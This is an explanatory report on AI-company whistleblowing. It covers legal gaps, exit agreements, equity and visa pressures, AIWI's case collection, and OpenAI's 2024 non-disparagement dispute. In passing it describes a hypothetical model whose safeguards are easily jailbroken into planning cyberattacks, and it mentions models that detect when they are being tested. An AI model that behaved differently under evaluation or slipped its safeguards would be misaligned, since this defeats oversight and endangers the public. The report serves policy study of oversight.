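# Why AI insiders choose journalists over protected reporting channels

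## The choice facing an employee who sees a danger

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger in an organisation by someone with inside knowledge. At a company that develops AI models, this insider may be a current or former employee, a contractor or an outside tester. Insiders matter in this industry because most of what outsiders know about a model comes from the company that built it. In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) called current and former employees some of the few people able to hold these companies to account. Thirteen people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the letter, six of them anonymously.

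California and the European Union now protect some people who report dangers from AI to the authorities, and members of Congress have proposed a federal law with the same aim. Even so, many of the known disclosures from 2024 to 2026 reached the public through the press.

### What an insider can do

An employee with a concern can raise it inside the company, with a manager, the safety team or the board. They can also take it to government (a regulator, prosecutor or legislator), take it to a journalist, or say nothing. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) sorts disclosures by recipient in much the same way: the employer, then government, then everyone else.

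These options often follow one another. More than 95% of whistleblowers first try to solve the problem internally, according to *Working with Whistleblowers* (2017), a guide from the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit that represents whistleblowers. The figure comes from a 2011 survey of business in general, so it may not fit AI companies. According to the same guide, people stay silent much more because they doubt that speaking up will change anything than because they fear reprisal. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) also identifies the expectation that nobody will act as the main deterrent. If this is right, a channel that protects people but does not lead to action will attract few reports.

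In a leak, an insider gives a journalist non-public company information without permission, usually on condition of anonymity. A protected disclosure is a report that legally protects the person making it from retaliation, based on what it says, who makes it and who receives it. Neither term means that the insider was right or wrong. The Government Accountability Project reserves "whistleblower" for people who disclose something of public interest, whether or not they give their names, and "leaker" for the anonymous source of any unauthorised information. An evaluator who anonymously tells a newspaper about a skipped safety test fits both descriptions.

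Retaliation is harm that an employer imposes on someone for making a disclosure. It includes dismissal, demotion and loss of pay or equity, as well as subtler harms such as isolation, poor appraisals or the removal of meaningful work. Some state doctrines give a remedy only for dismissal, so they do not cover the subtler forms.

### What the employer can do by default

Most American employees work at will, which means the employer may dismiss them at any time and for almost any reason unless a statute or court-made rule forbids it. Whistleblower laws are among these exceptions. In *A Right to Warn*, a podcast on AI whistleblowers, Rozenshtein, Bullock and Patja (2025) distinguish dismissal from two other risks of speaking up. The employer may withhold a benefit that was conditional on silence, or it may sue, for instance over trade secrets.

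Contracts make both of these easier. A non-disclosure agreement forbids an employee to reveal confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, and can cover even criticism based on public facts. OpenAI's exit paperwork combined the two until 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative. Courts sometimes decline to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but an employee cannot know in advance whether a court will. As the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out, an agreement can deter people even if a court would later refuse to enforce it.

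Trade-secret law adds a further risk. Since 2016, a federal statute has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover conversations with journalists. It also does not cover a confidential report to a regulator about a danger that breaks no law, although Bullock thinks a judge might excuse such a report on public policy grounds.

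Even when a whistleblower law applies, it seldom prevents retaliation. It typically lets the employee sue or complain to an agency afterwards, which can be slow. Wilson and colleagues note that the Labor Department's safety agency took nearly four years to investigate the retaliation complaint of John Barnett, who had raised safety concerns at Boeing.

### Who reports, about what, and to whom

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, counts more than 50 federal whistleblower laws, and states have their own. Railway workers, food processors and airline staff are covered by their own federal statutes, but AI workers are not. Under nearly all of these laws, protection depends on who reports, what they report, and to whom. Lawyers call these personal scope, material scope and channels, the terms used in the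 Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

Many whistleblower laws cover employees but not contractors, and AI companies often hire contractors for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its flaws. Evaluators who are employees report risks as part of their job, and Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may argue that this "duty speech" is ordinary work and deserves no special protection. Most statutes protect reports of lawbreaking, but only some also protect reports of dangers.

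Leaks usually fall outside whistleblower protection because of who receives them. An American appeals court addressed this directly in a case against Boeing. Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann audited the company's computer controls and complained repeatedly to managers about practices they thought might violate the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on corporate fraud. In 2007 both spoke to a reporter at the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*, and Tides forwarded internal emails and documents. Boeing monitored their work computers, confirmed the contact and dismissed them.

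The two auditors sued under the Act's whistleblower provision, which forbids publicly traded companies (Anthropic has been one since November 2026) to retaliate against employees who report certain kinds of fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. They argued that information in a newspaper story may eventually reach Congress or a regulator. Judge Silverman (2011), in *Tides v. The Boeing Co*, rejected this argument for the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, because it would protect almost any disclosure to anyone. "Leaks to the media are not protected," he wrote. The Act might well have helped the two men if Boeing had dismissed them for complaining to managers, but Boeing's stated reason was their disclosures to the newspaper.

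The ruling rests on the wording of one statute, and other statutes read differently. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, protects "any disclosure" of the listed kinds, and courts have applied it to disclosures to the press. Protection for public disclosures is therefore unprecedented at most for private employers, though Ganz and Koch call it unprecedented in the United States and advise against asking legislators for it. California's general whistleblower statute, the most important one for AI companies, is narrower, like the one in the ruling. It protects reports to public authorities and to people within the company who have authority over the employee or the power to deal with the problem.

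Bullock favours leaving journalists out for AI because disclosures to the press also reach competitors. The Institute for Law & AI adds that a public account of a dangerous capability could help others to reproduce it. The signatories of the 2024 letter accepted part of this reasoning. They agreed that employees should first use an anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent expert body, once an adequate process exists, but held that until then employees should stay free to go to the public.

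An anonymous source may hope never to need the law's protection, since a company cannot easily punish someone it cannot identify. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Whistleblowing to the Media* warns that any disclosure to the press, even an anonymous one, carries a higher risk of identification than a tip to the government. The firm makes money from whistleblower cases, so it has some interest in that advice, but the Boeing case shows how a source can be identified. Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove, because an employee must show that the employer knew or suspected who had spoken, and a source who tried to stay hidden may find that hard.

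### Equity and visas

Losing a job costs more at an AI company than at most others because much of the pay comes as equity (shares, options or similar instruments). Ganz and Koch, using self-reported data, put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. Employees usually earn this equity in instalments, known as vesting, and those who leave early forfeit whatever has not yet vested.

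Vested shares can also keep an employee dependent on the company if they cannot be sold freely. OpenAI (2025) states that any transfer of its equity without the company's written consent is void. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have arranged sales that let people cash out their holdings; the Canadian HR Reporter's *AI liquidity* gives an estimate of $14 billion over five years for early employees and investors together. Employees still depend on the company to arrange these sales.

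Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 reduced this dependence for its own staff but did not end it. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gives a reported figure of $232 billion in equity for roughly 5,300 employees, an average of about $44 million each, though individual holdings must vary widely. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Lock-up agreements, which bar sales for a set period, cover most of the rest, and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes a release in stages over about a year. Employees who have sold shares can better afford to lose their jobs, but a damaging disclosure might lower the price of any shares they still hold.

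Many people in the American AI industry hold visas sponsored by their employer, so dismissal threatens their right to remain in the country. Someone who has to leave will struggle to pursue a retaliation claim from abroad. Ganz and Koch therefore propose letting whistleblowers stay temporarily where there is reasonable cause to believe that what they disclosed took place. Concerns about money and immigration status apply to every route by which the company might learn who spoke, including its own internal hotline, and could push a cautious person towards anonymity or silence.

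### Dangers that break no law

American whistleblower law developed mainly to protect people who report lawbreaking, and few laws restrict what an AI model may be able to do. California's general statute protects only reports of violations. Forty-four states also recognise a public-policy exception to at-will employment, but Wilson and colleagues find that courts have required whistleblowers to point to a specific statutory violation. The signatories of the 2024 letter made this focus on lawbreaking their main complaint about existing protections, because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

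In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose routine tests reveal that its new model can, with a bit of jailbreaking (prompting that gets round the safeguards), plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff consider easy to evade, misrepresents the test results in public and otherwise ignores the danger. This may not be illegal, though a prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute that fits, more plausibly after a disaster than before one. An employee fired for confidentially reporting the results to a government agency might have had no legal recourse. California's SB 53 has since narrowed this gap for some employees.

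Bullock and Arnold expect the law to lag behind the technology, as it did with file sharing. Napster appeared in 1999, and in 2005 American courts were still deciding which file-sharing services were legal.

Some states already protect reports of danger, not only reports of crimes. Illinois covers any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and New York also protects reports of such dangers. The usual worry is that this broader standard would invite vague alarms or let a resentful employee give technical secrets to a rival. Bullock answers that the words "substantial and specific" exclude speculation, such as a Google employee's claim some years ago that a chatbot was sentient. To protect secrets, a law can cover only reports made to the government, without requiring that those reports concern crimes.

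A broken promise is an intermediate case. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. One way around this is to argue that the broken promise misled investors and was therefore securities fraud. But Wilson and colleagues note that this argument doesn't protect employees at a company that promised nothing. California now requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so some broken promises now violate the law there.

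### Two cases and five measures

Two hypothetical cases illustrate the difference between a danger that involves a broken promise and one that does not. In both, a safety evaluator at a large developer of advanced models has signed a confidentiality agreement, holds unvested equity and depends on an employer-sponsored visa.

In Case A, the company has published a safety framework that sets out the tests it will run before it releases a model. The evaluator learns that the company released a new model without running some of those tests, and internal records show the omission. The evaluator does not know whether the model is dangerous, because the skipped tests were meant to determine that.

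In Case B, the company ran every test it had promised, made no false statement about the results and broke no law. The evaluator has studied the results and believes the model is seriously dangerous, because it could help someone plan a mass-casualty attack and its safeguards will not hold. Managers heard this argument and released the model anyway. Other experts might read the same evidence differently, and the evaluator cannot say precisely how likely the harm is or how many people it would reach.

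An outsider could check the claim in Case A by comparing the framework with the test records. In Case B, the recipient would have to trust a technical judgement or redo it. This difference affects newspaper editors as well as regulators.

Five measures are useful for comparing the routes open to this evaluator. Speed is how soon someone who can change the company's conduct learns of the problem. Public pressure depends on whether customers, investors and politicians hear of the problem, and whether the company has to answer them. Legal safety is protection against retaliation and lawsuits, including how soon a remedy arrives and how much of the loss it covers. Confidentiality concerns who learns the evaluator's identity. It is separate from legal safety, because a source may stay anonymous permanently without any legal protection, or be fully protected even though the whole company knows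 who they are. The chance of regulatory action depends on whether the information reaches a body with the power to investigate, the expertise to understand it and legal grounds to act.

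## How often insiders go to the press, and what they say about the alternatives

Much of the evidence on how AI insiders raise concerns comes from one organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). It advises insiders, campaigns for stronger legal protection and publishes a collection of cases.

### AIWI's collection

AIWI searched for every known whistleblowing case at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. According to AIWI's *Case Studies*, it kept those that concerned AI safety or frontier AI companies. It had published 22 by March 2026. Six are about people whose names are public. The other 16 reached the public anonymously, through journalists, between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* explains that AIWI tracked 30 anonymous cases over those twelve months and considered these 16 relevant to AI safety.

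Most of the named cases are older and come from companies with large businesses outside AI. Jack Poulson left Google in 2018 over a censored search engine for China, and Timnit Gebru lost her job there in 2020 after executives blocked a paper on the risks of language models. Frances Haugen disclosed internal Facebook documents, Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, and Shane Jones complained that a Microsoft image generator produced violent and sexualised pictures. The remaining case is that of Daniel Kokotajlo and the other signatories of the 2024 letter.

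According to AIWI's labels, four of the six tried internal channels first: Poulson, Gebru, Krupski and Jones. Poulson spent about a month seeking answers inside Google before he resigned. Jones went to Microsoft's managers, then to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate, and still works at the company. When AIWI announced the collection, it wrote as if all six had started internally, but it classes the Haugen and Kokotajlo cases as external from the start.

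The entries name OpenAI in seven of the anonymous cases, xAI in six, Meta in two and Anthropic in one. AIWI's summary lists six for OpenAI and five for xAI, which leaves two cases unaccounted for.

Five of the 16 entries are weaker examples of an AI insider warning about a danger. One is about slow progress on Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, and another is mainly about the departure of half of xAI's founders. The sources for an entry on the use of xAI's chatbot to monitor federal workers were federal employees and others who knew the government's side. Another entry relies on a former Pentagon contracting official. The entry on OpenAI's subpoenas to its non-profit critics relies largely on people who gave their names, including Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee. A stricter count would keep only the other eleven, which include the leaks about Meta's chatbot rules and OpenAI's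 shortened safety tests.

The number of people behind each story varied widely. A single source described how OpenAI had built a custom version of ChatGPT to work out which employees had access to leaked information, while more than 30 current and former xAI workers spoke about requests for child sexual abuse material. AIWI also lists what followed each story. For example, French police raided xAI's offices days after the *Washington Post* published former employees' accounts. The article did not necessarily cause the raid, and AIWI seldom separates the effect of a leak from that of the news around it.

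### Reports that leave no public trace

All 16 anonymous cases went through the press because AIWI looked for disclosures that journalists had published. A confidential report to a regulator could not have entered the sample, so it cannot show what share of insiders choose each route or whether they prefer journalists.

A wider search would not have solved the problem, because confidential reports rarely become public. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, note that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. If 50 employees of AI companies had reported confidentially to regulators in AIWI's twelve months, and each report had a 2% chance of becoming public, there would still be about a 36% chance that none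 did. Those figures are invented, but they show why an absence of known reports is weak evidence that nobody reported.

Internal reports can disappear in the same way. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host, took part in OpenAI's red-teaming of GPT-4 and thought the project too small and the early safeguards ineffective. He took these concerns to the board, and OpenAI dismissed him from the programme. The public knows this because he chose to talk about it, most fully with Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. Labenz also donates to AIWI. Someone who raised a similar concern and got a satisfactory answer would have had less reason to mention it.

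Two further claims by AIWI need some care. It says that the sixteen anonymous disclosures in one year outnumbered the six named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. But AIWI published only some of the cases it found, and far more reporters cover AI companies now than in 2018. It also says that in each anonymous case the internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem. This is plausible for xAI, where former employees said that safety staff had repeatedly warned management. In most of the other cases, an outsider cannot check what an unidentified source tried first. AIWI relied on public information and invited the whistleblowers it could identify to comment, but it did not ask the companies for their side.

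The count is better treated as a minimum. At least 16 stories of this kind appeared in a year, from the few thousand people worldwide who, by Koch's estimate, are in a position to see the most serious problems. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) also includes a leak that is missing from AIWI's 16. In July 2025, xAI insiders gave *Business Insider* internal documents about a project that asked more than 200 employees to record their own faces to train the company's chatbot.

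### From managers to outsiders

Evidence from other industries gives a better idea of the order in which people try the routes. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Where the sources did not settle a question, Beri and Baker give a range whose lower end counts every unclear case as a "no".

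Half of the 30 whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation and half outside it. By their last report, at least 83% had reported outside it. At least 67% made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and at least 77% reported while they still worked there.

Other sources report that a higher share of whistleblowers start internally. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* cites SEC data showing that three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the matter at work, and the survey that the Government Accountability Project relies on puts the share above 95%. Much of the gap is probably due to differences between the groups. The 95% figure covers whistleblowers in general, many of whom never report outside their organization. Beri and Baker's lists consist of famous cases, including several leaks of state secrets where an internal complaint may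 have seemed pointless.

Journalists see a similar order. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, whose writer helped cover Edward Snowden's documents for the *Guardian*, reports that sources usually came to the media as a last resort. Almost all of them had already raised the concern informally and then tried an official channel without success. If AI insiders behave this way, they usually choose between a journalist and a regulator after a manager has failed to act, so how a company handles concerns internally influences how many people face that choice.

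Beri and Baker count newspapers and regulators in the same category of outside recipients, so their figures don't show how many people preferred one to the other. The choices of those who sought anonymity suggest a preference for the press, but only four people in the sample (13%) are known to have done so. All four gave their material to journalists or to WikiLeaks. They all stayed anonymous at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later exposed. Beri and Baker expect anonymity to be much more common among whistleblowers in general than in their sample, because a case is more likely to become famous if the whistleblower is publicly identified.

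Between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%), and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped those of at least 17%.

At least 26 of the 30 acted partly for moral reasons, and eight had some financial motive. Money could have been the sole motive only for Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud. But only four people used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample provides little evidence about what rewards would do if they were widely available. Beri and Baker recommend rewards for AI, citing experiments in which they increased reporting. Rewards could also give insiders who hope for one a reason to go to the regulator before a reporter, because the SEC, as Koch recalls, has declined to pay for information that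 was already public.

The Government Accountability Project thinks a sense of futility keeps more people quiet than fear of reprisal does. In Beri and Baker's cases, fear of retaliation was present in 43–83% and doubt that anyone would act in 40–83%. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the study doesn't show which matters more. It also draws on people who spoke out despite such concerns, rather than those who stayed quiet.

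These figures may not apply well to AI. With only thirty cases, the true share who start internally could be anything from about a third to two-thirds, even if the lists were representative. The sample leaves out people whose reports led nowhere and people who never reported, and it ends in 2020, before today's AI companies became prominent. In 43% of cases the whistleblower's organisation was a government body, and most of the organisations had more than 10,000 employees, about twice as many as Anthropic. These limits don't affect the broad pattern of whistleblowers moving from internal to external channels, which studies of less famous cases have also found.

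### What employees know about their options

AIWI's survey is the most direct evidence on why someone at an AI company might skip the official channels. AIWI sent separate links for each company through its own contacts and later also publicly invited responses. Koch described the first results to Labenz in 2025, while the survey was still open.

About 55% of respondents did not know about the whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have. The large majority had received no training on it. Roughly half had low confidence in their ability to judge whether something was a serious risk. All respondents were either "not very confident" or "not at all confident" that the government would understand a report or act on it, and more than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

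Koch gave these percentages without the number of respondents or the exact questions, which limits what we can conclude from them. Even if AIWI had picked 20 people at random and all of them had agreed, the result would still be compatible with about one in seven of their colleagues disagreeing. AIWI did not pick its respondents at random, and people who know AIWI, or who take the trouble to answer a survey about whistleblowing, may trust their employer and the government less than their colleagues do.

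AIWI has also developed a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part, and AIWI plans to publish a report. Because the answers are anonymous, AIWI checks that respondents are genuine partly by asking questions that only employees of these companies should be able to answer. Every question is optional, including which company the respondent works for, so comparing companies may be difficult.

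Insiders' reasons are clearer from their comments than from the percentages. One said they would not approach the government without knowing the right person or agency. Another expected official internal reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than open retaliation such as dismissal. According to Koch, some respondents believed that for something important, their only option was to "go straight to a journalist". Koch thinks they were wrong and wants them to know that lawyers and support groups exist. But someone who believes a journalist is their only option will go to one, however good the protected channels are.

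Employees can also strengthen a whistleblower claim by accident. Koch described a former Google employee who had complained internally about research misconduct and was later dismissed. The employee had used the word "fraud" in some of the emails, which helped bring the complaint under whistleblower law. The case ended in a settlement.

Doubting one's own judgement is a particular problem in Case B, where the evaluator believes that a model is dangerous but no rule has been broken. One respondent worried about turning minor issues into major crises. A reporter can call other experts before publishing and a regulator can investigate, but the evaluator has to decide alone whether to raise the concern, unless there is someone safe to ask. AIWI's Third Opinion service is meant for this situation. It lets insiders put questions to independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential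 information or where they work.

### The companies' own channels

When AIWI began a campaign in 2025 for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, all six companies it targeted said they had internal channels, but only OpenAI had made its policy public. xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that its policy was private because it applied only to xAI employees (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). One company, which Koch has not named, answered AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

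OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a public row over its exit agreements. Transformer's article criticises the policy for being general and offering few specific protections. Reports also go through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute. Koch thinks the policy reads well but contains risks that an employee would probably miss.

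Anthropic made its whistleblowing policy public in late 2025. OpenAI updated its policy in 2026, and The Information presented the change as going further than Anthropic. At least these two companies now publish their policies, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to have an internal reporting channel.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (November 2025) scored eight companies on their whistleblowing policies. Three earned points for provisions specific to AI safety, such as protection for reporting a breach of the company's own safety framework, and five earned none. All eight scored zero for staff training and for independent certification of their whistleblowing systems. Some of these zeros may reflect missing information, since several companies had published nothing to assess.

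The companies' own answers are more favourable. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), all four companies that responded said they protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring certainty. The questionnaire lists violations of a company's safety framework, such as the skipped tests in Case A, separately from credible safety concerns that may violate no policy, such as the dangerous model in Case B. A policy could therefore cover one evaluator and not the other.

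Even a policy that covers both may offer an employee little protection. AIWI points out that employees who report a breach of a voluntary safety framework are protected only if the company's policy gives them rights they can enforce in court. Without such rights, an employee who reports that the company broke its safety commitments has to trust it to keep its promise not to retaliate.

Employees also lack evidence about what happens to reports. In 2025 none of the six companies published how many reports it received, how it resolved them, or how many people complained of retaliation. Koch knew of none that shared these figures even with its own staff. Firms in other industries often publish them. A few years of such figures would probably be more persuasive than another promise of protection to someone who suspects that a report would change nothing.

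### Objections that preceded a dismissal

In early January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after a leave of absence. She had raised concerns about child safety and opposed "adult mode", a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had announced in October 2025. OpenAI says it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague and that the decision was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She denies discriminating against anyone. The *Wall Street Journal* made the dispute public, and Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* and TechSpot summarise its reporting.

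Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, stress how soon the dismissal followed the objections. They concede that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation, and argue that this uncertainty is itself a message to the remaining staff. They seem right about the effect on colleagues, who cannot see the personnel file and have to guess. But their argument doesn't help establish whether the dismissal was retaliation. The timing is some evidence that it was, but it would look the same if a genuine complaint against the employee had happened to arrive in the same months. The case is therefore not a confirmed example of an internal channel failing.

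Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued in California in June 2026 over a similar complaint. Kim claims to have repeatedly told supervisors that the company was neglecting safety while developing its chatbot, Grok. According to the lawsuit, as described in Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), xAI dismissed Kim in September 2025, before a planned presentation to its leaders about safety issues. No court has ruled on these allegations.

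Both objections were internal, and outsiders learned of them only after the employee had left, from a newspaper in one case and a court filing in the other. AIWI's collection of 22 cases includes neither.

### Resigning before speaking

In autumn 2026 two people instead left their companies and then criticised them, or the industry, under their own names. David Robinson had been in charge of transparency for the safety team at OpenAI. In an *Atlantic* essay, he described OpenAI as a company that "has thrived by trial and error", according to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The essay argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

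Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September drew far more attention. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience at 100 million. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that within days three senators with very different views on AI were backing the same bill. Few leaks have produced as much public pressure as quickly.

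Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving after four months, because employees must stay six months before any of it vests. Giving up the shares made his warning more credible, since he could say that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". However, he still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's competitor.

Axios called Coxon a whistleblower, but his interview with Mills differed from most of the disclosures in AIWI's collection. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later. He also said that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, which researchers had already discussed in public. A regulator would have found no specific violation to investigate. To issue a similar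 warning, the evaluator in Case B would have to give up the unvested equity and the visa, and backing it with test results would break the confidentiality agreement.

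## OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024: one grievance, two routes

Between May and July 2024, people from OpenAI complained to both journalists and the Securities and Exchange Commission about contracts that discouraged staff from speaking about the company. Few other cases in AI allow such a direct comparison of the two routes. The comparison is imperfect because the journalists heard first and the complaint to the commission focused on a different part of the contracts. Outsiders also don't know whether the same people used both routes.

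### What departing staff had to sign

Employees leaving OpenAI received an exit agreement with a general release (a promise not to bring claims against the company) and non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms. According to *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), the agreement barred them from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it.

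People who signed only kept equity they had already earned, and those who refused, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose it. The news site Vox, which published Piper's reporting, obtained a separation letter that gave departing employees 60 days to sign. In two cases the exit documents expired after only seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer. One company representative wrote that "we're just doing things by the book". An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

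One former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI then dropped its threat to cancel his equity but told him he could not take part in future tender offers, the sales that a private company arranges for its shareholders. He would have kept his shares with almost no way to sell them, and the company could still have said truthfully that it had never taken anyone's vested equity. The founding documents of the holding company for employee shares also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holding to zero and decide who could join a sale.

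Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He risked losing nearly $2 million in equity, which was 85% of his family's net worth at the time, according to AIWI. He wrote publicly that he had quit OpenAI after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Because he had not signed, he could also tell people that the agreement existed and what it might cost him. Most of the others who left signed and could not, which helps explain how a practice that began in 2019 stayed out of the news for five years.

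Kokotajlo expected to lose the money. OpenAI later said it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity, including that of people who refused to sign, so he appears to have kept his.

### From the first report to the open letter

The public part of the dispute lasted less than three weeks.

- 17 May 2024: Vox published Piper's first report. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, had just resigned, and the report explained why former employees were saying so little. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. Piper's sources understood this as a change of policy.
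- 18 May: Sam Altman apologised on X for the provision on cancelling equity. He said that he had not known about it and that the company was changing its paperwork.
- 22 May: Vox published leaked documents. Altman had signed the holding company's papers in April 2023, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day deadline. Altman and other executives took questions from staff that day, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported. OpenAI also told Vox that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from theirs.
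- 23 May: OpenAI wrote to former employees. The message, which CNBC (2024) saw, confirmed that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed, and that the company would not enforce the non-disparagement terms.
- 4 June: The signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* published their open letter.

The release excluded agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described it as covering "a majority" of past employees. According to a forum post cited by AIWI, the agreements had bound more than 500 people, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. The small number of confirmations is weak evidence that OpenAI broke its word, because former employees had little reason to announce that they had been released and could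 not safely say so if they were still bound.

OpenAI also gave up only its power to punish criticism. Former employees still owed it confidentiality, and the open letter was largely about that remaining duty. Its signatories wanted AI companies to make four commitments. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with vested equity. They would set up a verifiably anonymous process for employees to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would support a culture in which staff could raise concerns with all of these and the public, provided trade secrets stayed protected. And they would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

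The last commitment is the most contentious because it covers sharing confidential material with the public. The signatories added that employees should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily. They also accepted that an adequate anonymous process should come first, so a company that wants to keep its employees away from journalists has to build a channel that works. The signatories did not specify who decides whether a channel is adequate, and a company and a worried employee would probably disagree about that in the most important cases.

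Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five of them, all former employees, signed by name. The four current employees signed anonymously, less than two weeks after the company had apologised for discouraging criticism. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024 one or more people from OpenAI, who remained anonymous, filed a complaint with the SEC through Stephen Kohn of the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. On 1 July the firm followed up with a seven-page letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, asking for an immediate investigation.

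Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists four alleged violations. OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses allegedly made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Employees also allegedly had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements secret, and give up any financial award from the government for reporting. The complaint was about contact with the government, whereas Vox had focused on money and public criticism.

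The complaint may have covered more than the contracts. *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024) describes a request to investigate "the underlying issues or misconduct" that employees may have been too intimidated to disclose, but does not specify what those were.

The complainants sent a copy of the letter to Congress, and the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, gave it to the press. The Washington Post (2024) published the story on 13 July. The information reached a newspaper through Congress, the reverse of the path the Boeing auditors had described in court. Grassley's office told reporters that it had received the letter from "legally protected whistleblowers", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. An insider who writes to a sympathetic legislator can therefore get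 publicity without contacting a journalist, but someone else chooses the timing and the newspaper.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Removing those terms did not address the complaint that employees needed permission to talk to the government.

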